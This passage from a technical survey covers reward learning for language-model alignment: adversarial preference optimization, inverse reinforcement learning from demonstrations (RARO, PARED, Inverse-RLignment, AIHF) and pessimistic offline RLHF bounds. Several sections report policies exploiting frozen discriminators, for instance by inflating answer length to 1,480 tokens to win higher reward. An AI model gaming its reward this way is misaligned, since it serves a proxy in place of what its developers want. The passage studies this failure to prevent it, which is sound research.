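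Removing the preference loss harmed the reward model more than any other ablation. A reward model trained only to tell demonstrations from the policy's responses predicted human choices correctly 56.58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the researchers found it too poor to train a policy. Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with the plain margin lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points and doubled the calibration error.

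The extra-training ablation, which is meant to show that the demonstration pairs matter, is harder to interpret. Its reward model apparently continued from an already trained one, while the standard adversarial reward models each started afresh from LLaMA-7B. The ablation's 63.53% is well below the 66.73% of the first adversarial round. The difference is only 0.6 points in the fairer comparison, with the adversarial reward model that also continued from an earlier one. Continued training gave the best policy in the second round but failed in the third, for reasons related to the instability of joint training.

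### Repeated play or extra data

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* attributes these gains to the reward model's adaptation to a changing policy. The timing does not fit that explanation well, because about 3.7 of the 4.5 points arrived in the first round, before the policy had trained against any reward model. The data had changed by then. The first adversarial reward model was trained on 20,000 demonstrations and about 80,000 additional pairs, none of which were used to train the baseline.

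The later rounds give a cleaner estimate because only the policy's responses changed, while each new reward model started from the same network and used the same comparisons and demonstrations. Refreshing the responses added 0.34 points in the second round and 0.49 in the third. A first-round reward model trained on responses from the LLaMA-2-based model instead of Alpaca reached 67.05%, practically the same as the second round. With 4,700 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The error on the difference between two reward models is probably smaller, because they share test pairs. Accuracy on a separate validation set also rose in each round, so the small gain from repeated play may well be real.

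The DPO and RRHF results provide even less evidence about repeated play, because those policies trained for only one round. Only the rejection-sampling policies trained for three rounds. Among these, the adversarial version's lead over the ordinary one widened from round to round, but a better reward model that stayed fixed might have produced the same pattern.

They also tested whether simply fine-tuning the policy on the GPT-4 answers would work better. An Alpaca model fine-tuned this way scored 2.18 on an independent reward model, while the adversarial DPO version scored 2.61. But ordinary DPO scored 2.35 without using any GPT-4 answers, so much of this advantage comes from DPO. The adversarial RRHF version scored 1.99, below plain fine-tuning. The missing comparison is with a policy first fine-tuned on the GPT-4 answers and then trained with ordinary DPO.

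Researchers could separate the effect of the game from the effect of the data by training two reward models for several rounds on the same comparisons, demonstrations and number of pairs. One would get fresh responses from the current policy in each round, and the other would always get responses from the starting policy, so any difference in the results would come from the adaptation. A third reward model could pair the demonstrations with rejected responses from the original dataset, which would show whether the policy's own responses matter at all. People should also label new responses from the trained policies, because the reported accuracies come from old comparisons of other models' responses, while the game is supposed to help on responses that the policy has only recently started to produce.

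Extra pairs can also improve a reward model without an adversarial game. *West-of-N* (2024) mixed human comparisons one to one with synthetic pairs produced by self-training. This improved the reward model about as much as collecting more human comparisons did.

The closest published control uses only demonstrations. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-5-Chat from 200,000 of its answers. In one run they trained a discriminator on the student model's responses and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating the discriminator, training remained stable for the rest of the run. Both versions used the same teacher answers, so the difference here came from continuing to update the discriminator.

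This doesn't settle the question for *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, whose reward model is also constrained by human comparisons. The two-response example shows that even a perfect discriminator becomes wrong when it is frozen, unless something else constrains the policy. Continued updating did not remove the drift towards longer answers either. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, although the teacher's averaged 329. This happened even though Chi and colleagues considered length when choosing which version of each model to report.

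Training the discriminator on a mix of new and older responses also seems to work better than using only the newest ones. Ma and colleagues replaced half of each discriminator batch with pairs from earlier in training, keeping the teacher data and the amount of discriminator training the same. The students' average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two student models and three judges. In the two-response example, if recent policies produced A half the time, mixing in their responses reduces the initial reward gap from 2.77 to 2.01, so the reward reacts less to the latest policy. The discriminator also keeps training on mistakes that the policy has stopped making but could make again.

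### When the demonstration should not win

In every adversarial pair, the demonstration is labeled as the better response. This assumption was reasonable in 2023 for GPT-4 demonstrations and a 7-billion-parameter policy, but it becomes less accurate as the policy improves. It was doubtful from the start for stock refusals, because a policy that declined a harmful request and explained why, or suggested a safe alternative, would still lose to a generic apology.

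Even when the labels are correct, a discriminator can learn the wrong features, because it needs only some way to distinguish the two sources. A stronger model's formatting or frequent phrases may be easier to detect than its better judgement. The 56.58% accuracy without the preference loss fits this explanation, since learning to tell GPT-4's answers from Alpaca's helped little in predicting which of two other answers people would prefer.

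Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar problem when they trained policies with DPO. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and built preference pairs in several ways. One method paired GPT-4o's answer as the winner with the model's own answer as the loser. Another used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the model's own answers. The choice made almost no difference on general benchmarks. On prompts asking for harmful content, however, the models trained only on their own answers were the safest, and those trained with a stronger model's answers as the winners were the least safe.

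With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the winners from the losers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned superficial differences in style. The researchers did not train a separate reward model or include human comparisons, so the result applies more directly to the discrimination game on its own than to *Adversarial Preference Optimization*.

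One remedy is to check the assumed winners before training on them. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on pairs of responses, assuming that a larger or better-prompted model's response was better than a smaller or worse-prompted model's. They found that this assumption was often wrong and that the resulting noise made training unstable. They therefore discarded evasive and suspiciously short winners, then kept a pair only if a second reward model, trained on ratings from a question-and-answer website, agreed with the label. About 13,000 pairs remained, and the reward model trained on them chose the better response 76% of the time on a benchmark of 221 comparisons. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* has no such filter and relies on the human comparisons to outweigh any demonstrations wrongly treated as winners.

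## Learning rewards from demonstrations without preference labels

Some methods learn the reward from demonstrations alone, without human comparisons. Their theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of finding a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and learns a policy.

Taken literally, that definition is too weak, because a reward that gives every response the same score makes any behaviour optimal and so fits every set of demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming that the demonstrator is more likely to choose responses with higher reward.

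### The likelihood of a demonstration

Language-model versions take the demonstrator's probabilities from the KL-penalised objective of ordinary RLHF. For a fixed reward r, the policy that maximises this objective is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where the normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y' | x) · exp(r(x, y')/β) over all responses y'. A reward that scores everything equally now predicts the reference policy's own responses, so it fits badly if the demonstrations look different. Learning the reward means choosing r to make the demonstrations as probable as possible under π_r. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out the connection that gives the method its name. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this problem is the dual of finding the most random policy whose average features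 match those of the demonstrations.

The log-likelihood of one demonstration is

log π_r(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

The last term is intractable because it sums over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens.

Training a policy gets round the sum. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, show that the KL-penalised score of any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The divergence is zero if π is π_r and positive otherwise, so

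β log Z(x) = max over π: E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Substituting this into the log-likelihood turns the search for the best-fitting reward into

min over r, max over π: J(π, r) − J(demo, r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the discrimination game with a KL penalty.

In the gradient, samples from the policy replace the constant. The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to y's score is (p(y) − π_r(y))/β, where p(y) is the share of demonstrations that are y. Training therefore raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers the scores of the policy's responses. This update matches the gradient only if the policy has fully adapted to the current reward. In practice, the policy takes only a few steps between reward updates, so its samples only approximate π_r.

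In the earlier example, response A makes up 80% of the demonstrations and the reference policy produces it 20% of the time. With β = 1, the reward for A rises relative to the reward for B until the gap is 2.77, where π_r also produces A 80% of the time. Unlike the plain discriminator's gap, which vanished at this point, this one remains, because without it the KL penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference.

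### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

As with preference data, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the likelihood. Here, this is because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one reference response removes this ambiguity.

Other ambiguities are harder to remove. The gap of 2.77 depends on the assumed β and reference policy. It would be 5.55 with β = 2, or 1.39 with the original β and a reference policy that produced A and B equally often. The demonstrations are the same in each case, so they cannot determine how much better A is than B.

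Most prompts also come with a single demonstration. An unconstrained reward model would raise that response's score without limit and learn nothing about other responses, so its usefulness depends on how it generalises. If all the demonstrations are correct, polite and long, a reward for any one of those properties would fit them. A comparison can separate the properties, for instance when someone prefers a short correct answer to a long wrong one.

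### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the same demonstrations directly. If the reward model and the policy could represent anything, both methods would end with the same policy, so any advantage of learning a reward must come from practical differences. Fine-tuning trains the policy only on the demonstrator's text, while a reward also lets the policy train on its own responses, including responses to prompts without demonstrations. Developers can also use a reward to choose among several responses.

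Many models write reasoning before they answer, but demonstrations often contain only the answer. Cai and colleagues point out that the likelihood of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could precede it. A reward that depends on the answer alone avoids this sum, and the policy can find its own reasoning by trial and error.

### A critic that reasons

The RARO method uses one language model as both policy and critic. In both roles, the model writes out its reasoning and is trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

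In a simpler version, the critic saw one answer at a time and classified it as the expert's or not. As the policy improved, the critic could only guess, and its rewards became noise. RARO's critic instead sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or chooses a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and, in the best setting for mathematics, 0.55 for a tie. A critic that cannot distinguish the answers would average 0.5 by guessing, so a tie earns it more. The policy receives 1 when the critic picks its answer as the expert's and a smaller amount for a tie. This pairwise version no longer follows exactly from the likelihood derivation.

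Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry writing, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. For poetry, GPT-5 compared each of the model's poems with the expert's.

| Method | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B | DeepMath accuracy, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
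|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Three rounds of DPO, expert answers as winners | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat every method that lacked an answer checker. Some of its lead over fine-tuning comes from reasoning itself, because fine-tuning on bare answers teaches a model to answer immediately. On Countdown, a larger token budget did not help the fine-tuned model, while RARO reached 61.3% when allowed 4,096 tokens. But fine-tuning on answers with reasoning written by the original model scored only 12.5% on Countdown and 48.6% on DeepMath. Reasoning helped much more when the policy learned it under the critic's reward.

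Removing the critic's own reasoning also lowered accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model, from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the level of supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy was 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time and 38.6% without the tie option. These figures have standard errors of about 1.9 points, so the ranking of the ablations is uncertain.

### Rewards for parts of the reasoning

RARO gives one reward for a whole answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) instead uses demonstrations that include the reasoning and trains a critic to score individual tokens. It compares scoring at the end of the response, every 15 tokens and at every token.

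They also changed the two classes the critic learns to distinguish. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any policy response that reaches the expert's final answer. The negative examples are policy responses that reach a different answer and copies of the expert's reasoning with errors inserted. Since both classes contain text from the expert and the policy, the critic gains less from recognising which of them a text came from.

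The tests covered three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedReason) and a broad set of difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro). The version with a single score at the end beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. It led by 14 to 16 points on GSM8K, but its other four wins were by less than 2 points, within the margin of error. Finer scores were less reliable. With a score at every token, Qwen2.5-7B got 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning.

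The method needs no separate answer checker, but when the expert is right, matching the model's final answer to the expert's is nearly the same as checking it. Developers could reward that match directly, and a related comparison suggests that this would work at least as well, since plain reinforcement learning on correct final answers beat the learned reward in all nine combinations. The stronger argument for a learned reward is that it can also score reasoning at test time, when no expert answer is available.

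The learned reward can also indicate where reasoning goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the steepest fall in the reward. When every token was scored, the steepest fall came within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The inserted errors were changed numbers and swapped operators, much like those in the critic's training data, so the result may not carry over to subtler mistakes.

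### Updating the classifier or training it once

In the ideal case, the game is unnecessary. The best classifier for distinguishing demonstrations from the reference policy's responses has the score log(p/π_ref), which for β = 1 is already the reward that maximises the likelihood. In the two-response example, this score again gives a gap of 2.77, and a policy trained on it with the KL penalty would stop at 80%. But a real classifier learns from a limited sample of the reference policy's responses, so its scores can be badly wrong on the responses a later policy produces.

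Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, measured the effect of such errors with a deliberately simple reward called PARED. PARED represents each response with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model, the proportions of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from policy responses using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the response is a demonstration.

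GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, and each audience had its own classifier. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's, and the win rates below exclude ties. Supervised fine-tuning alone had a win rate of 79.0%.

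| Features | Policy's starting point | Classifier trained once | Classifier updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | Fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The 58.1% result reflects a failure of the frozen classifier, which had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. The policy's average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and by the end a random policy response outscored a random demonstration about 92% of the time. With classifier updates, the average length stayed near 648 tokens. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports the same kind of failure with a frozen discriminator.

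Removing length as a feature worked nearly as well as updating. Without the length feature, the two schedules differed by about a point, which is within the error. Updating therefore helped mainly by correcting for length, which the policy could exploit. The classifier has eight named features, so developers can find an exploitable one by reading its coefficients, but a neural reward model has no equivalent list.

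PARED's advantage over simpler methods is less clear. DPO on the same demonstrations, applied after fine-tuning, reached 82.0%, not far below PARED's 85.8%. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 73.8% from the same starting point, so learning the weights from demonstrations seemed to help. But with Gemma 3-4B as the policy, the simple average won 75.9% and PARED won 61.8%. PARED avoids new preference labels, but it still relies on earlier judgements of quality, because its scoring model had already learned what people consider helpful.

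PARED's clearest advantage was with little data. With only 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning won 57.9% and PARED about 65% from either starting point.

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) train the classifier only once. They first fine-tune the policy on demonstrations, then train the classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's responses from the original model's. They don't train the classifier on the demonstrations themselves, because it could identify them by a stronger model's formatting or choice of verbs. Both sets of responses come from nearly the same network, so differences between them should mostly reflect what fine-tuning changed.

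Training the fine-tuned model on this score pushes the policy further in the direction that fine-tuning moved it. Suppose fine-tuning has raised A from 20% to 80%. The best classifier then scores A higher by 2.77. Further training from the fine-tuned model with β = 1 would raise A to 98%, well above its share of the demonstrations. That helps if A is the better answer, but it would also exaggerate any mannerism fine-tuning introduced.

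The experiments used the classifier for best-of-n selection and did not train a policy on it, which limited the scope for exploiting its errors. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and judged the results. On harmlessness prompts, with GPT-2 as the policy, the selected responses beat the fine-tuned model's in 68% of cases and lost in 18%. On helpfulness prompts, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they won in 93% and lost in 3%. Against responses selected by a reward model trained on human comparisons, they won in 42% of cases and lost in 23% on harmlessness, but won in 32% and lost in 38% on helpfulness. So a reward learned from demonstrations can rival one learned from comparisons, at least for small models and a judge that may favour its own style. Classifiers selected worse responses when trained on the demonstrations themselves.

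### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Developers who have both kinds of data can fit one reward to both. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, call this Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). The reward minimises

L(r) − w · E_demo[ log π_r(y | x) ],

where w sets the weight of the demonstrations. If w is zero, the problem separates into the two stages of ordinary RLHF. Otherwise, rewriting the likelihood as a min-max problem gives the same formula as *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, up to the weights. Training again alternates between the policy and the reward model.

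Li and colleagues work out how the joint method differs from ordinary RLHF for a small, fixed set of responses. Suppose 800 of 1,000 demonstrations are A and 200 are B, but people prefer A in only three of ten comparisons. Ordinary RLHF multiplies the odds from the two sources, 4 to 1 and 3 to 7, so its policy produces A 63% of the time. The joint method pools the counts, so the ten noisy comparisons have much less influence and its policy produces A 803 times in 1,010, or about 80%.

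Pooling demonstrations and comparisons makes sense if both measure the same thing. But people may write response A more often than response B because A is easier to write, and still prefer B when they see both. The comparisons then contain information that the demonstrations lack, and the larger set of demonstrations outweighs it.

On dialogue data, with models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, AIHF scored higher than ordinary RLHF and stayed closer to the starting policy. The scores came from another reward model, and the demonstrations were 10,000 preferred responses from the comparison dataset. AIHF also led in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. That test used six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics, which do not directly measure whether people prefer the answers.

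### Quality or resemblance

A reward learned from demonstrations initially measures how closely an answer resembles the demonstrator's answers. It measures quality only if the features that distinguish those answers are also the ones that make an answer good.

An ablation by Fanconi and colleagues tests this most directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a critic that learned only to distinguish expert reasoning from the policy's. The reward's correlation with answer correctness was only 0.18, and the policy reached 31% accuracy. When they labelled policy responses with the expert's answer as positive examples, the correlation rose to 0.47 and accuracy to 56%. Adding the corrupted copies raised the correlation to 0.54 and lowered the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11, but accuracy hardly changed. The critic learned about quality mostly because of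 how the researchers labelled its examples.

PARED's classifiers were also better at telling demonstrations from policy responses than at choosing among responses from one model. They ranked a random demonstration above a random policy response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When they chose the best of 16 responses from a single model, their choice beat a randomly picked one only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues attribute part of this to the 16 candidates being very similar. In the runs that started from the fine-tuned model, the judge preferred the policy's answers even though the policy's features moved further from those of the demonstrations, so closer imitation cannot explain the gain.

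A learned reward can also be tested on another policy's responses, because a score that only reflects patterns specific to one policy should be little help in choosing among another's responses. Fanconi and colleagues used critics built on two other models to choose among 16 responses from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 2 to 13 points higher than with random choice in all 18 combinations, including those where the critic had trained on a different subject. Majority voting, which needs no reward, also improved with more responses, but weighting the votes by the reward worked best.

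RARO's critic can also choose between two policy answers, although it trained on pairs that always included an expert answer. Using it to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the smallest model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The critic must therefore have some ability to recognise correct answers, though part of that ability may come from the original model. In mathematics, resembling the expert's answer is also nearly the same as being correct. Poetry has no correct answer, and Cai and colleagues report that training rewards oscillated there. They also warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, so any single version is a doubtful measure of quality.

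There is little evidence that these policies surpass their demonstrators. RARO's poems won four times as often as the fine-tuned model's but still lost to the expert's about three times in four. In *Inverse-RLignment*, one model outscored GPT-4 on harmlessness according to an independent reward model, but the higher-scoring model had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and a content filter had blocked some of GPT-4's answers to the test prompts.

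## The lowest reward that still fits the preference data

Unlike methods that learn from demonstrations, a pessimistic method needs only a fixed set of comparisons. It scores each policy using whichever reward model gives it the lowest reward while still fitting the comparisons, then chooses the policy with the highest score. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new.

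### Confidence sets

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyzed linear rewards, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers describing the response, such as a language model's activations just before its last layer, and θ is the list of weights to learn. Fitting θ to the comparisons gives an estimate of the true weights. With high probability, the true weights lie in a confidence set, an ellipsoid around this estimate that is narrow in the directions the comparisons test often and wide in the others.

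The inner problem then has an exact solution. The lowest score that any θ in the ellipsoid gives a policy is

(estimated score) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖.

In this formula, φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, and v is a fixed reference vector that is also subtracted in the estimated score. Σ summarizes the feature differences in the comparisons, λ is a small constant, and f is the radius of the ellipsoid. The radius shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

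Suppose each response has its own weight and people compare each response only with a common baseline. The penalty for a response is then proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of comparisons it appears in. Say response A won 70 of its 100 comparisons and response B won its only one. The best fit puts A 0.85 above the baseline and B as high as the model allows, perhaps 3, so a policy trained on these scores chooses B. If the penalty is 4 after one comparison, it is 0.4 after a hundred. Subtracting the penalties gives pessimistic scores of 0.45 for A and −1 for B, so a policy trained on them chooses A.

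Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can persist by constructing a problem with four possible responses. In this problem, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the restriction to linear rewards. Their confidence set R contains every reward model in the chosen class whose log-likelihood on the comparisons is within a fixed amount of the highest. They then solve the pessimism game over R, choosing the policy whose lowest margin over the baseline is largest. They acknowledge that this is computationally hard in general, because evaluating even one policy requires searching all of R.

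### The baseline

The objective subtracts the baseline's score because comparisons give information only about differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them determines the second weight but gives no information about the first. Each response's own score includes the first weight, so without a reference vector both penalties grow without limit as λ shrinks. If the reference vector v equals the second response's features, the second response has no penalty and the first has a penalty of at most f.

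The baseline's margin over itself is zero under every reward model, so the policy with the best worst case has a worst-case margin of at least zero. If the true reward is in the confidence set, that policy is at least as good as the baseline. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the responses in the preference data as the baseline, which guarantees that the trained policy is no worse than those responses.

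### A worked example of the penalised form

Liu and colleagues replace the confidence set with a penalty, the preference loss L(r), so any reward model in the class is allowed but is penalised for fitting the data poorly. In an example adapted from theirs, one prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the data consist of a single comparison, which a won against b. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the baseline always answers a, and there is no KL penalty, so the policy maximises and the reward model minimises η[ J(π, r) − J(base, r) ] + L(r).

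The preference loss, −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), is lowest, at 0.313, when r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 0. Ordinary reward modelling only minimises this loss, which does not constrain r(c). If r(c) is also 1, maximising reward does not favour a over c. A slightly worse fit, with r(a) = 0.9 and r(c) = 1, raises the loss only to 0.341 but makes c the highest-reward response, although c is actually the worst of the three in the original illustration.

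The penalised objective settles the matter:

| Policy | Least favourable rewards | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | r(a) = 1, r(b) = 0, r(c) anything | 0.313 |
| Always b | r(a) = 1, r(b) = 0, r(c) anything | 0.313 − η |
| Always c | r(a) = 1, r(b) = 0, r(c) = 0 | 0.313 − η |

A policy that answers a with probability p is worth 0.313 − η(1 − p), so for any positive η the best policy always answers a. The values for b and c are equal, but b's is low because the comparison is evidence against it, and c's is low because there is no evidence about it.

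The result depends on using a baseline that the data cover. If the baseline always answered c instead, setting r(c) = 1 would cancel a's advantage without worsening the fit. The policies "always a" and "always c" would then tie for η up to about 0.27, and above that "always c" would score higher on the objective.

### The guarantee and its premises

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far their policy π̂ can fall short of any competing policy π. Let r* be the true reward, N the number of comparisons and R the top of the reward range, which starts at 0. If the KL weight β is 1/√N and η is a particular multiple of 1/√N, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

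J(π, r*) − J(π̂, r*) ≤ [ √6 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) ι + 4 KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√N).

The complexity term ι is the square root of log(n_cover/δ), where n_cover is the number of reward models needed to approximate every model in the class closely. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the comparisons test the competing policy. Writing A(π, r) for the margin J(π, r) − J(base, r), and Δr for the difference in score between the two responses in a comparison,

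C = max over r: [ A(π, r*) − A(π, r) ] / √( E_data[ (Δr* − Δr)² ] ),

or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the amount by which a reward model underrates the policy, and the denominator is the typical size of its errors on the comparisons. In the example, with baseline a, the coefficient for "always b" is 1, because the data consist of exactly the pair that matters. If only 1% of a larger dataset compared a with b and the rest concerned unrelated responses, it would be 10. For "always c" it is infinite unless c's true reward is zero, because a reward model can underrate c without making any error on the data.

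A sketch of the argument, without the KL term, shows what each premise does. Let r_π be the least favourable reward model for the competing policy. Since r* is itself one of the permitted reward models, and π̂ has the best worst case,

ηA(π̂, r*) + L(r*) ≥ ηA(π, r_π) + L(r_π).

Rearranging gives

A(π, r*) − A(π̂, r*) ≤ [ A(π, r*) − A(π, r_π) ] − [ L(r_π) − L(r*) ] / η.

If r_π has a typical error of e on the comparisons, the first bracket is at most Ce. This error also raises the preference loss by at least ke² for some constant k, apart from sampling noise of order 1/N. The shortfall is therefore at most Ce − ke²/η plus the noise divided by η. For any e, this is at most C²η/(4k) plus the noise divided by η. If η shrinks as 1/√N, both terms shrink at the same rate.

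The first premise is that the true reward belongs to the class. Otherwise, the argument fails at its first step, because the least favourable reward in the class could be more favourable than the true one. This premise is doubtful for language models. Annotators disagree, so no single reward produced the labels, and a network of a given size may not match human judgement everywhere.

Developers cannot check the second premise, coverage, because C depends on the unknown r*. Zhan and colleagues, who introduced this coefficient, show that it is at most √C_tr when the baseline is the data's own response distribution. C_tr is the largest ratio of a whole response's probability under the competing policy to its probability under the data distribution. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if the competing policy is up to 5% more likely than the data source to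 pick each token, it can be 131 times as likely to produce a given 100-token response.

Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that, when N is large, every method has an expected shortfall of at least order √((C_tr − 1)/N) on some problems. They also prove that good coverage of individual steps is not enough when people compare only whole responses. Restricting the class of reward models can still make C much smaller than √C_tr, because what the model learns from one response then constrains its scores for others.

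### How large the bound is

The bound is far too loose to predict a language model's performance. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 5, so that the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. Let the coverage coefficient be 1 and the complexity term 10, and ignore the KL term. The bound is then about 273,000/√N. No policy can fall short by more than 5, the full reward range, so the bound is informative only once it drops below 5, which takes about three billion comparisons. By comparison, the InstructGPT reward model used rankings on 33,000 prompts.

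Even these assumptions are generous. At that number of comparisons, a complexity term of 10 corresponds roughly to a linear reward with three weights.

Most of the three billion comes from the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 here. Score gaps of 4 and 5 correspond to choice probabilities of 98.2% and 99.3%, so it takes many comparisons to tell them apart, and the bound allows for the case where every comparison is this uninformative. If rewards ran only from 0 to 1, about 29,000 comparisons would be enough. The bound of Zhan and colleagues has a factor of about 150 instead of 22,000, and it grows with C rather than C². With its unspecified constant set to 1, it would fall below 5 at about 90,000 comparisons. Much of the three billion is therefore due to this particular method and proof rather than the difficulty of the problem.

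The theorem doesn't settle how to set η either. For 60,000 comparisons and rewards up to 5, it gives a value of about 0.000009. Liu and colleagues chose 0.005 for their experiments, based on performance on held-out data.

The bound's structure is more useful than its size. It depends on how well the data cover one good policy, not on the reward model's errors on the responses of π̂. For a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward, the corresponding bound has an extra term for how much the reward model overrates the policy that training selects. Optimisation makes this term large because it favours overrated responses. Pessimism removes the term, so the data need to cover only some good policy, not every policy that training might reach. This suggests that developers gain more from comparisons among good responses than from comparisons spread over everything a model could write.

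### A game without an explicit confidence set

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a practical version with a provable guarantee. They point out that adding the preference loss as a penalty with an arbitrary fixed weight does not preserve the guarantee. This is consistent with the theorem above, in which the weight on the loss relative to the score, 1/η, has to grow with √N.

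Their method first fits an ordinary reward model r̂ and then holds it fixed. A second, adversarial reward model r minimises

J(π, r) − J(base, r) + λ E[ |Δr − Δr̂| ],

where the expectation runs over pairs from the original data source, which need no labels. The policy maximises its score under r, and the two alternate.

The absolute value gives the penalty a threshold. Suppose a policy is at most C_tr times as likely as the data source to produce any given behaviour. To lower that policy's margin by one point relative to r̂, the adversarial model has to differ from r̂ by at least 1/C_tr on average over the data pairs, which adds a penalty of at least λ/C_tr. If λ is larger than C_tr, this penalty is greater than the one-point reduction. A well-covered policy therefore keeps its fitted score, and only policies outside the data's coverage get a lower one.

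The method needs the same number of labelled comparisons as that of Zhan and colleagues, but more unlabelled data. Halving the permitted error multiplies the unlabelled data needed by up to 16, compared with 4 for the confidence-set method.

Kang and Oh tested the method on a simulated robot arm, not on language models. They used eight tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons each and generated the labels from the true reward. Their method had an average rank of 2.125 among five methods, against 2.316 for the best alternative, which trained a policy on an ordinary fitted reward. Results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, the adversarial method succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, while the alternative almost never did. At a sweeping task, the adversarial method succeeded only 27% of the time, compared with 87% for the alternative.

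The comparison doesn't isolate the value of pessimism, because the alternative trained its policy with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm that Zhu and colleagues list as a heuristic way of adding pessimism. Cautious offline methods can succeed with a meaningless reward by staying close to good data, but Kang and Oh avoided this common problem by using datasets on which random and constant rewards fail.

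### An online version

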